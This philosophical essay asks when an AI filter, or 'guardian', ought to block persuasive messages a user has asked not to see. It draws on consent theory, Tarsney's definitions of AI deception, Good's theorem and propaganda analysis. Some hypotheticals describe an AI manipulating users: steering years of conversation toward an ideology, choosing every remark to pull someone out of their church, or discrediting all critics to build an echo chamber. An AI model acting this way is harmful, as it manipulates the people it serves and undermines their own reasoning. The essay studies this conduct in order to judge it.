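The philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines a version of the Ulysses story with Subtle Sirens, whose song permanently changes what listeners want but leaves them calm and rational. Sun (2025) reports in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* that Dougherty thinks the crew would wrong this Ulysses by keeping him tied up. An honest essay resembles the Subtle Sirens, since its reader ends up calm and able to explain the change. But the same is true of the AI that Dai described, which steers years of conversation towards one ideology.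 A calm state of mind may entitle people to withdraw their consent, but it doesn't rule out manipulation.

### Parfit's Russian

Derek Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian is closer to the devout user, because he binds himself against a change of opinion rather than a passing frenzy. In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her husband as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

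Parfit thinks that people can normally release others from promises made to them. Most people believe, he says, that anyone who is thinking clearly can always do this, whatever the promise's wording. A general who orders an attack at dawn, and tells his troops to disregard any later order, can still call it off. If a friend once asked you to refuse them cigarettes, you may still refuse because they are addicted, and Ulysses's crew may keep him tied to the mast because he faces extraordinary temptation. The Russian, however, is thinking clearly. His wife can believe that he has not released her only if she thinks she made the promise to someone else, the young man she married, who has in a sense ceased to exist.

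Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning defeats the young man's plan. If the middle-aged husband is another self, the young man was signing away another self's inheritance, and on Parfit's account nobody can bind another self by a promise. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her, and that she is a widow if the man she married no longer exists.

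A user who wants to bind their future opinions therefore faces a dilemma. If they are still the same person when they later want to read the essay, they can withdraw the instruction. If they have become a different person, the earlier user had no authority over what that person reads. This slightly oversimplifies, since Parfit treats the connection between selves as a matter of degree. Beck accepts that the wife may keep some of her obligation, but then the husband also keeps some of his power to cancel it.

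The Russian accepts that his ideals may fade, and his document only stops his later self from acting on the change. A filter tries to prevent the change itself, so the later self who would object never appears.

### Unforeseen messages and second thoughts

People can agree to things whose details they don't know. A patient consents to an operation without hearing about every cut, because they know roughly what will happen and how badly it could go. Similarly, a user who asks a guardian to block arguments against their religion can foresee the familiar ones about evil and miracles. But suppose the guardian intercepts a former treasurer's evidence that the church's leaders have emptied its pension fund. The wording of the request covers this message, since it might well change the user's mind about the religion, but the user was probably thinking of theology when they made the request.

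The guardian could ask the user, but a question specific enough to be useful would reveal the message. Otherwise it has to guess what exception the user would have made if they had thought of the case. The user's consent doesn't cover that case, so the guardian is relying on a hypothetical judgement, much as Tarsney's standard does.

The fourth premise raises the question of whether a user could give up the right to withdraw. Sun argues that nobody can give up that right when they consent to what others do to their body. Her example is a woman, Jessica, who told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begged him not to. He pushed her, and she said afterwards that she was glad. Sun thinks he wronged her anyway, because irrevocable consent can never be informed enough and because people must remain able to protect their bodily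 integrity.

Sun limits her claim to high-stakes bodily consent and accepts that people can give away property for good. Her argument from information applies to a filter, because a user deciding today cannot know what they would be refusing to hear in ten years, but her argument from bodily integrity does not obviously apply. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, gives a more general explanation for putting present consent above past consent. This rule serves people's interests in flexibility and in others not being mistaken about whether they consent. A guardian acting on an instruction several years old could easily be mistaken about whether the user still consents.

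Sun argues for low standards for revoking consent, partly because nobody does wrong by *not* pushing a person who had agreed to it. Switching off a filter carries a risk that is absent in the cliff case, because it leaves the user exposed, and a fraudster might begin by talking them into it. A guardian could reasonably ask for a day's delay, but a permanent refusal would be much harder to justify.

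### Why a guardian might respect a refusal

None of this shows that a guardian should push arguments on people who have said they don't want them. Someone who has decided to stay with a chronically ill spouse may not want an assistant to keep forwarding thoughtful articles in favour of divorce. Even if they don't suspect the articles of being manipulative, they may want the question closed, because reopening it every week would spoil part of what they value in the marriage. A nun might regard doubts about her vocation in the same way.

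Medical ethicists have debated a related problem about Ulysses contracts, in which people with recurring mental illness authorise treatment in advance and ask doctors to disregard a later refusal. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) defends these contracts as protecting authenticity, roughly living by what one cares about most, and rejects the usual defence that they strengthen patients' control over themselves. Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract*, takes the harder case of patients who are competent when they refuse. Davis argues that enforcing the contract can still respect their autonomy, but denies that doctors respect autonomy by looking back to past wishes or merely by giving patients what they want at the moment.

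Franklin-Hall's *Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a condition that accounts for many of these cases. People have authority to bind themselves only if what they say now expresses the values they will still hold later, and does so better than what they say then. Recovering gamblers usually meet this condition, because they still want to be free of gambling even while they beg for the money. The Russian does not meet it if he has stopped caring about socialism. The devout user's request has authority while they still believe, even in a month when grief makes them waver, but loses it once they have really stopped believing.

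A guardian applying this condition has to tell whether the user is wavering or has really changed their mind, which is hard for an outsider and often for the user too. The condition also works better for commitments to act than for factual beliefs. The spouse can read the case for divorce and still keep the promise to stay, but a person who avoids geology to keep believing that the earth is young isn't keeping a promise to anyone.

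### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Consent depends on what the user has said. Tarsney's standard depends on what they would say if they knew more. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, offers three linked definitions:

- A person is in **semi-ideal conditions** for a question or choice if they have seen all the available information relevant to it and have had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.
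- A statement is **deceptive** about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is **manipulative** about a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further from what they would endorse in those conditions.

Information is "available" if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because they don't require the person to draw the right conclusions from the information, reason well or have unlimited time. Tarsney keeps them modest so that researchers could put real people in roughly this position and observe the result. A person endorses a belief or choice if they judge it appropriate for themselves as they actually are, including their limitations.

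He avoids a standard based on truth or on the evidence because it would license paternalism. Under such a standard, an AI could hide evidence of vaccine side effects to produce the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. His definitions also ignore what the persuader intends. Whatever his motives, Dr Rasmussin manipulated his patient if and only if she would have endorsed the expensive treatment with full information and time.

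In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that definitions like Tarsney's count simple, less dangerous behaviour as deception and miss what is distinctive about the strategic kind. Berger instead requires a strategic deceiver to represent the claim as false and aim to make someone believe it. The objection matters if a guardian is going to accuse people, because an honest missionary whose sermon misleads a listener by Tarsney's standard is not a liar. Tarsney designed the standard for AI output, which he thinks should meet stricter requirements than human speech.

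### A worked example

Suppose a user has a credence (a subjective probability) of 0.3 that a sacred text had several authors, but would endorse 0.7 in semi-ideal conditions. If *p* is the present credence, *q* the semi-ideal one and *r* the credence after a message, the message is deceptive when |*r* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|. A forged manuscript that lowers the user's credence to 0.2 is therefore deceptive, because it leaves that credence 0.5 away from *q* instead of 0.4.

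Tarsney also counts a message as deceptive if it moves someone in the right direction but overshoots by too much. For cases more complicated than a single yes-or-no question he suggests a measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when someone is nearly certain of what they should regard as doubtful. The two measures can disagree even in this simple example:

| Credence after the message | Plain distance from 0.7 | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
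|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 (no change) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

Suppose a speaker leaves the user 99% certain of a true claim that the user would, on reflection, have thought only fairly likely. The speaker has helped the user if we measure how close the user's belief is to the truth, but has misled them if we measure how close it is to what they would believe on reflection. A guardian that worries about fanaticism as well as error has a reason to use the second measure.

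Now suppose the guardian deletes a careful essay that would have moved the user's credence from 0.3 to 0.6, where their semi-ideal credence is 0.7. The user stays 0.4 away from that credence, as before, but would have been only 0.1 away without the filter. Tarsney defines deceptive *statements*, and a silent filter makes no statement. But his account of manipulation already compares a person's choice with what they would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened. A natural extension is that a filter misleads if it leaves the user further from their semi-ideal belief than they would have been without it, as this one does. A guardian that delivers the essay with an undeserved warning could deceive even under Tarsney's original definition, if the warning lowers the user's credence.

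The verdict depends on what else the filter blocks. If forgeries would otherwise have brought the user down to 0.1, a filter that blocks everything and keeps the user at 0.3 is better for them than no filter, but worse than one that removes the forgeries and delivers the essay.

### Where the two standards conflict

In the example, the filter passes the test of consent because the user chose it, but it fails the test of reflection because it keeps them from a belief they would endorse. Both results reverse if a guardian slips the essay into the reading list of a user who has refused it, since the user moves towards 0.7 against their stated wishes.

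Tarsney accepts some interference of this second kind. He would like AI-generated content to carry context from other AI systems that check whether it is misleading. He acknowledges that this departs from a free marketplace of ideas, where listeners may choose which arguments to avoid, and he calls the approach minimal paternalism. He argues that AI is improving so fast that manipulative speech might do serious harm before people learn to be sceptical of it. This argument supports adding a note to something the user is already reading, but it gives much less support to delivering an essay the user asked not to see.

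Tarsney's distinction between beliefs and choices removes part of the conflict. Whether the text had several authors is a matter of belief, and whether to read about it this year is a choice. A nun who had studied everything might put the probability of several authors at 0.7 and still approve of her actual self's decision to leave the essay unread while she looks after the dying. If the guardian blocked the essay, it would keep her from a belief she would endorse, but it would also carry out a choice she would endorse.

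### Objections to reflection

Shlegeris doubts that people accept this kind of standard when their identity is at stake. The definition applies to them whether or not they accept it. If a believer would keep the faith after seeing everything, that faith is their baseline, and a stubborn reasoner's baseline likewise reflects their stubbornness. But some people would deny that the better-read self has any authority. The young Russian could say that years spent with the landlords' arguments would turn him into the corrupted husband he warned his wife about. This reply is weak on factual questions, because he would have to explain why more evidence would make him a worse judge. It is stronger when the disagreement is about ideals.

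The credence a user would reach may also depend on the order in which information arrives. A perfect Bayesian reasoner, who weighs each piece of evidence by the rules of probability, ends at the same credence in any order. Tarsney's conditions assume only an ordinary person, who may be attached to whatever they read first. Suppose the user would reach 0.8 after reading the critics first and 0.5 after reading the defenders first. A forgery that moves them from 0.3 to 0.2 misleads on both baselines, and an essay that moves them from 0.3 to 0.6 misleads on neither. A message that moves them from 0.3 to 0.75 takes them further from 0.5 but closer to 0.8, so by plain distance it misleads only on the 0.5 baseline. The guardian could object only to messages that mislead on every reasonable order, which would make the standard vaguer but still usable.

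Someone also has to estimate what the user would endorse. Evaluators could measure people's beliefs before and after exposure to an AI's output, and again after a long, well-informed inquiry. Tarsney calculates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and concludes that evaluators would have to automate much of it. But an automated estimate might simply reflect the opinions of whoever trained the system. For small changes, at least, a guardian needs to know only whether *q* is above or below the user's present credence, not its exact value. This makes the task easier on questions with a large public record, but on a disputed religious doctrine people disagree about the direction itself.

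### When values change

Reflection may also have no correct answer to reach. A user who reads everything about who wrote a text should get closer to the truth about its authorship. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to how much they should value obedience, and the reading itself may change what they value. The user would then approve of their own values both before and after the reading, and would not be a neutral judge at either point.

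In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly influence both. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, whatever the merits of the new values. She mainly suggests judging this by how far people determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

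Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts, and could have stopped at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. Finley had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system kept supplying videos about it. She considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and sees elements of both in Finley's. She reaches these verdicts without deciding whether jazz is worth loving, so a guardian could apply the same test to religion without taking a side.

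Ammann thinks it is also a mistake for AI systems to prevent legitimate changes. One of her arguments, taken from Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. She adds that writing values down tends to fix attention on whatever the description captures. Students and teachers who focus on grades, for example, may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. Similarly, an assistant that recommends hobbies to fit a person's recorded tastes makes them less likely to discover new ones. A guardian working from a list of the user's present convictions would make the user less likely to discover new religious and political views.

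Ammann describes the account as provisional, and self-binding is a hard case for it. The young Russian determined the process himself, but he did so to prevent any later correction. One reader of her work compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might welcome such a change both beforehand and afterwards, even though they could not have reversed it partway through. Ammann saw the appeal of this but remained wary of giving up legitimacy for better outcomes.

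Her criteria still separate two cases that consent and semi-ideal belief handle badly. If a user gradually leaves a church through their own reading and is free to stop at any time, the change is legitimate even if no fact settles which values are better. The change would be illegitimate if an AI had steered the user out of the church by choosing every remark for its effect. Whether it was sensible to ignore a particular argument along the way is a separate question that depends on what the user already knew about the argument and its source.

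## When it is reasonable to refuse to hear an argument

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can look at more evidence for free before making a decision should never expect to do worse by looking. If this applied to all persuasion, no user would have a reason to ask a guardian to block an argument. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds arguments similar to Good's in two earlier works, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

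### Good's theorem

Suppose someone has to choose an act *a*, and its value *u*(*a*, *h*) depends on which hypothesis *h* is true. Expected utility is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who chooses now can get at best

maxₐ Σₕ P(*h*) *u*(*a*, *h*).

Someone who first learns which of several possible observations *e* is true can choose the best act for each one, and so expects

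Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ Σₕ P(*h* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the person could always do what they would have done without looking, and some observations may reveal a better option.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which gains $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. To add some numbers, suppose the bettor gives Red Rum a 0.4 chance of winning. Betting would lose 20 cents on average, so they stay out. A tipster then offers a free forecast, which is right 80% of the time whether the horse is going to win or lose. A forecast of a win raises the probability to 0.73, so the bettor bets only if the tipster predicts a win. The expected gain from listening is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 20 cents, compared with nothing from refusing.

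The proof depends on several assumptions, most of which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out:

- Looking costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Looking doesn't affect how well any of the acts would turn out.
- The person will update correctly, moving their credence in *h* to P(*h* | *e*), and will then choose the act with the highest expected utility.
- Their basic desires will stay the same.
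- Exactly one of the possible observations is true, and the person learns which.

Now suppose a bookmaker pays the tipster to forecast a win every time. A bettor who knows this stays at 0.4, doesn't bet and loses nothing. A bettor who still thinks the tipster is 80% reliable moves to 0.73, bets, and loses 20 cents on average. The theorem therefore still holds when a persuader selects what to say, provided the hearer allows for the selection. Here, that means updating on the fact that this tipster chose to forecast a win, rather than treating the forecast as honest. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos showing that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget, think wishfully or cling to their beliefs.

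Persuasion can violate the other assumptions too. A fraudster who discovers that someone answers messages may send them more, so even the first reply may not be free. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography sensibly declines to learn first who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. The spouse who doesn't want weekly articles in favour of divorce can object on similar grounds. A persuader may also change what the user wants, and the user may then use the new information for purposes they reject today.

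Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can be a mistake even for someone with none of these problems. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance shows where the hand is to within one position, so if it points at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd" although the hand is at an odd number. When the hand is at an even number, "odd" looks twice as likely. Suppose the viewer can bet on either answer, and a bet costs 60 cents and returns a dollar if it wins. The viewer will buy the losing bet after every glance, and can work this out before looking. The example assumes that people can't always tell exactly what evidence they have, since a viewer who knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could deduce that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers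 dispute this assumption. It seems at least as plausible for a long conversation as for a clock, because few people could say exactly which remarks influenced them.

### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument in 1972 for the opposite conclusion, that anyone who knows something should resolve to ignore all evidence against it. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his steps. Applied to a woman who knows some proposition *p*, they run roughly as follows:

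1. If she knows *p*, knows that *p* entails *q*, and concludes *q* on that basis, then she knows *q*.
2. If *p* is true, any evidence against *p* is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
3. She knows *p*, and she knows step 2.
4. She can therefore know that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
5. If she knows that some kind of action leads to a result that she wishes above all else to avoid, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
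6. Accepting evidence against *p* would cost her a true belief or give her a false one, and she wishes above all else to avoid that. She should therefore resolve now not to let any evidence against *p* influence her.

Gilbert Harman gave the standard reply in 1973, that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that made it look misleading. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a driver knows that her car is in the car park, and can infer that if her reliable colleague Doug reports otherwise, his report will be misleading. Doug then tells her he saw a tow truck take away a car just like hers. She can't now dismiss his report as misleading, because after hearing it she no longer knows where her car is.

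Kripke pointed out that his argument concerned a resolution made *in advance*. A quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid Doug, never hear the report, and so keep the knowledge. A user who has a guardian block all evidence against their religion is doing much the same thing. Harman's reply explains why they should take the evidence seriously once they have it, but not why they should let it through.

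Harman's reply also doesn't cover weak evidence. If someone knows a coin is fair and the first few tosses come up heads, they still know it is fair, but it would be dogmatic to give the run no weight. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, question the argument's first step, which philosophers call epistemic closure. They find it implausible that the driver, merely because she knows where she parked, could know even before Doug speaks that all future evidence against her belief will be misleading.

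Good's theorem can be used to argue against a dogmatist who plans to ignore future evidence. Bob Beddor argues that ignoring free evidence is irrational, and that it is also irrational to intend now to do something one can foresee will be irrational. A dogmatist who gives *p* a probability of 1 and updates correctly will never change their mind, so they have no need to filter evidence. If they give it 0.98, they admit that they might be wrong, and they can expect to do at least as well by looking at the evidence if Good's assumptions hold.

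The 2016 paper instead accepts Kripke's conclusion, arguing that it is not irrational to ignore all evidence against something one knows if one cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Kripke later added that dogmatism is sometimes a rational strategy. But people can think they know something when they don't, and Biro, in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, argues that their attitude to evidence depends on what they *think* they know. A young-earth creationist and a geologist may both be sure that they know how old the earth is. Even if Kripke's argument is sound, it justifies only the geologist in ignoring the other, but the creationist will probably think it applies to him.

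### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends refusing to engage with some arguments. People are open-minded towards an argument if they are willing to lose confidence in their own view after spending time with the argument, finding each step compelling and failing to expose a flaw (definition quoted in McCormick, 2024, *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*). Fantl thinks people should not be open-minded towards an argument they know is misleading, and that they can know this even when they can't find the flaw. For example, someone shown a clever proof that 1 equals 2 is right to reject it even if they never find the hidden division by zero.

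Fantl adds that lacking expertise can be a way to know that an argument is misleading. An expert who searches an argument for days without finding a flaw has some evidence that there isn't one. An amateur who finds no flaw has less reason to change their mind, because they would probably have missed one anyway.

Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep knowing something after dismissing a relevant counterargument. There is some reason for doubt, because the ignorance that stops an amateur from judging the argument may also make them a poor judge of the belief it attacks. People who reject a false proof that 1 equals 2 know independently that it doesn't, but someone who rejects a historian's case about the authorship of a sacred text may have no comparable knowledge. Ballantyne also asks whether there is a better conception of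 open-mindedness than Fantl's. A person who can't answer an argument might say that they need more time, without giving up their belief or dismissing the argument.

Fantl also thinks people sometimes shouldn't engage with a misleading argument even closed-mindedly, because discussing it while unwilling to change one's mind can be manipulative or ineffective. But McCormick argues that such engagement can be fruitful. Fantl replies in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that it is difficult to help people change their minds while presenting oneself as taking an "objective stance" towards them, which roughly means treating them as people to manage rather than reason with.

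A guardian could use Fantl's position to justify filtering out yet another argument that the earth is flat. The position would be harder to apply to the devout user's request, because the guardian would first have to decide whether the user *knows* that the religion is true.

### Arguments that would sound convincing either way

A person can have reason to discount an argument without knowing that its conclusion is false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading pseudohistory when he was young, especially Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. The book seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. They traced the story of Noah's flood variously to the fall of Atlantis, a change in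 the earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to trust archaeology professors and ignore any further arguments.

His reasoning can be written with odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Let *H* be the claim and *C* the event that the persuader's argument for it sounds convincing. Bayes's rule gives

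odds of *H* after *C* = odds of *H* before × P(*C* | *H*) / P(*C* | not-*H*).

Suppose the hearer starts with a credence of 0.2 (odds of 0.25). An ordinary speaker produces a convincing argument 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The ratio of these rates is 3, so hearing a convincing argument raises the odds to 0.75 and the credence to about 0.43. Another persuader can argue for nearly anything, and sounds convincing 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The ratio is only about 1.06, so a convincing argument raises the credence to about 0.21.

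| Persuader | Convincing if the claim is true | Convincing if it is false | Ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| Can argue anything | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

A convincing argument should move the hearer less when it comes from a more skilled arguer, because a skilled arguer can make false claims sound convincing too. In the extreme case that Alexander describes, false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the hearer should keep their original credence.

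It is hard to estimate how often the persuader would be convincing about something false. Alexander got a rough estimate from mutually exclusive theories that had each convinced him. At most one could be true, so the rest were false. A guardian could do something similar by having an AI argue the opposite case to the user. If the user found both cases equally compelling, they would know not to put much weight on how compelling either felt.

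A hearer may know the right ratio and still not use it. Suppose a user realises that they would react to the second persuader as they do to ordinary speakers. That persuader will sound convincing in about 91% of conversations (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90), and each time the user will end with a credence of 0.43 instead of 0.21. Good's assumption of correct updating fails here, and it may be reasonable for the user to refuse the conversation. But if a warning from the guardian were enough to correct the mistake, the user could listen safely without a block.

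The calculation discounts only how convincing the argument sounds, not premises or data that the user or guardian can check. A mathematical proof that software has checked line by line, for example, deserves belief whoever sent it. Suppose the silver-tongued persuader claims that the church's leaders have emptied its pension fund, and produces a bank record that the guardian confirms is genuine. If such a record would exist with probability 0.5 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the user's credence should rise from 0.2 to about 0.71. A persuader who could search thousands of records for a suspicious one would raise the 0.05, which is part of the problem with true but one-sided persuasion.

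Alexander goes further than this reasoning allows when he says that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a new theory of the Bronze Age was right. A ratio of 1 only justifies keeping the credence he had before. He applies the policy himself only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends that people whom a clever talker could argue into anything use it much more widely, though he supports this with anecdotes.

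He also admits that it has a drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Doctors seem to compromise by ignoring most exciting new studies, many of which are false, and waiting for organisations that review the evidence to tell them what to conclude. A new finding can still change medical practice, but only after someone has checked it.

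A person without such an institution keeps whatever they already believed. Alexander's rule of thumb for most people is to reject beliefs that sound weird, but he notes that in some circles the belief that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. His policy would therefore protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

### Distrusting one persuader or every outsider

Alexander stopped listening to pseudohistorians after they had misled him, but he went on trusting archaeologists. A community can instead teach its members to distrust all outsiders before they have heard any of them speak. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, calls a community that has actively discredited outside voices in this way an echo chamber. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Exposure to evidence can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

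A guardian that silently deletes every criticism of a user's church creates a bubble, and turning it off might be enough to let the arguments in. If it also keeps telling the user that the critics are dishonest, it is helping to build an echo chamber, and the user still wouldn't believe anything the critics said after it was turned off. Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber may require someone to rebuild their whole system of beliefs.

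In what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, a speaker asserts something and warns that opponents will say the opposite. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) observes that a hearer who is justified in taking a speaker's word can normally also assume that the speaker has considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. The hearer therefore has reason to accept the warning too. When the opponents later say what the speaker predicted, their testimony has little force because the hearer has already taken it into account. Begby calls this epistemic inoculation.

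Suppose a member of a congregation is 90% sure of a doctrine, which is odds of 9 to 1. Three independent historians then argue against it, and each objection is three times as likely if the doctrine is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 9 to 27, and the member's credence to 0.25. But if a trusted pastor has convinced the member that outside historians would attack the doctrine whether or not it was true, each objection has a ratio of 1, and the credence stays at 0.9 however many historians object. The same calculation justified ignoring the persuader who can argue anything, but here the member got the ratio from someone with an interest in the answer.

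*Against Evidential Preemption* (2026) grants that speakers often use preemption but denies that it gives hearers a good reason to discount what opponents say. A prediction alone does seem too weak. If the pastor says that geologists will tell the member the earth is old, the member has learned what geologists think and should immediately count that as evidence. The geologists' testimony loses its force only if the member also has reason to believe that they would say the same thing even if the earth were young, or that the pastor has examined their evidence and found it inadequate. But a member with no way to check may reasonably believe the pastor. As Nguyen observes, someone inside an echo chamber can reason conscientiously and still go wrong because of what the people around them have taught them.

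Guardians will have to warn users about some sources, and these warnings can be more or less sweeping. A guardian might tell its user that a particular sender's last five claims about the church were false. The user could check that, and the sender could recover some trust by being right later. If the guardian instead said that anyone who criticises the church wants to destroy the user's faith, every new critic would seem to confirm the warning, including a former treasurer with genuine bank records. Under the narrower warning, the user would still have reason to look at those records, even if the discredited sender forwarded them.

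## Screening by technique and screening by conclusion

A guardian can't warn its user about a sender it knows nothing about, so it needs a rule for screening the message itself. The rule can look at either how the message tries to persuade or what it argues for.

We can treat each message as a pair (*t*, *c*) of a technique *t* and a conclusion *c*. In *screening by technique*, the guardian's verdict depends only on *t*, so if it blocks (*t*, *c*), it also blocks (*t*, *c′*) for every other conclusion *c′*. In *screening by conclusion*, the verdict depends only on *c*, so if the guardian blocks (*t*, *c*), it also blocks (*t′*, *c*) for every other technique *t′*.

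Suppose a user who believes that a sacred text had one author receives four messages:

| | Several authors | One author |
|---|---|---|
| **Cites evidence** | 1. "The text has two names for the same mountain, and the vocabulary changes with the name." | 2. "The same rare turns of phrase occur from the first chapter to the last." |
| **Calls names** | 3. "Only cowards still cling to a single author." | 4. "Only enemies of the faith talk about several authors." |

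A guardian that screens out name-calling blocks messages 3 and 4. A guardian that screens out the conclusion that the text had several authors blocks messages 1 and 3, and delivers message 4 with its insult. Both deliver message 2 and block message 3, so an observer who saw only what happened to messages 2 and 3 could not tell which rule the guardian was following.

Other rules depend on facts outside the pair. Screening by source would block message 1 if it came from a historian on a blacklist, but deliver the same words from anyone else. Screening by the persuader's interest would block it if the sender was selling a book about the several authors. Screening by truth would block it if the text had only one name for the mountain. But if the guardian also checks whether the conclusion is true, and believes the text has a single author, it will block messages 1 and 3, just as a conclusion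 rule does.

A rule that screens by conclusion can also be worded as if it screened by technique. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, wrote in 1923 that people call advocacy "education" when they believe in the cause and "propaganda" when they don't (reported in Hobbs and McGee, *Teaching about Propaganda*). A guardian that defined name-calling as "insulting the faith" would block message 3 and deliver message 4, even though its settings mentioned only a technique.

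### The argument for technique and the swap test

Screening by technique is attractive because it seems unable to take sides. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule that depends only on technique treats two messages alike if they differ only in their conclusion.
2. Such a rule can't favour one conclusion over another, so it can't entrench what the user already believes.
3. The techniques on its list contribute no reasons, so the user loses no reasons when the guardian blocks them.
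4. The rule therefore protects the user's reasoning and leaves their conclusions open to challenge.

The *swap test* checks whether a guardian follows such a rule. A tester writes a counterpart to a message, with the same form and the opposite conclusion, and gives both to the guardian. Messages 1 and 2 are one such pair, and messages 3 and 4 are another. The guardian should reach the same verdict on both messages in a pair.

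One pair proves little, because any detector makes mistakes. Suppose a tester tries 200 pairs, and in 30 of them the guardian blocks one message and delivers the other. If it blocked the critical message in 15 of those pairs and the devout one in the other 15, it is probably just unreliable. If the split is 25 to 5, the tester should suspect bias, because a guardian equally likely to err on either side would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one test in 3,000.

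A guardian that blocks everything or delivers everything passes the swap test, so passing doesn't show that the guardian can recognise manipulation. It also doesn't show that a guardian which is fair about authorship will be fair about divorce.

Failing the test doesn't always prove bias either, because some messages have no honest counterpart. If a message cites a large trial in which a vaccine worked, the tester would have to invent a trial to argue the opposite, and a guardian that checks facts should notice. The messages in each pair need to make claims that are about equally well supported, or the test will penalise the guardian for checking facts.

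### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organisation, taught screening by technique to the public between 1937 and 1942. Its first collected volume (1938) described three ways to deal with propaganda: suppress it, answer it with counter-propaganda, or analyse it. The Institute chose analysis. Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded it with $10,000 from the department-store owner Edward Filene. Schiffrin (2022) recounts in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* that Miller had helped to send the socialist Eugene Debs to prison for a speech against the First World War, and later felt that propaganda had tricked him into supporting the war.

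Miller's list of seven devices appeared in the Institute's newsletter in November 1937:

- **Name Calling** attaches a bad name, such as "heretic" or "Red", so that people reject something without examining the evidence.
- **Glittering Generalities** attach a virtue word, such as "freedom", so that people approve without examining the evidence.
- **Transfer** borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as a church or a flag.
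- **Testimonial** uses someone's endorsement, or in reverse someone's condemnation.
- **Plain Folks** presents the persuader as an ordinary person like the audience.
- **Card Stacking** omits, distorts or invents facts.
- **Band Wagon** urges people to follow the crowd.

Several of Miller's illustrations come in pairs that suit a swap test. His testimonials include one that calls the union leader John Lewis's plan for organising labour splendid and one that calls it bad. For Transfer, he imagines a cartoonist who draws Uncle Sam rejecting a budget for unemployment relief, and another who draws him approving the same budget. Card Stacking fits less well with the other devices because a reader can't recognise it from the wording alone. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis called it the hardest device to detect, partly because readers often lack the information needed to expose a lie.

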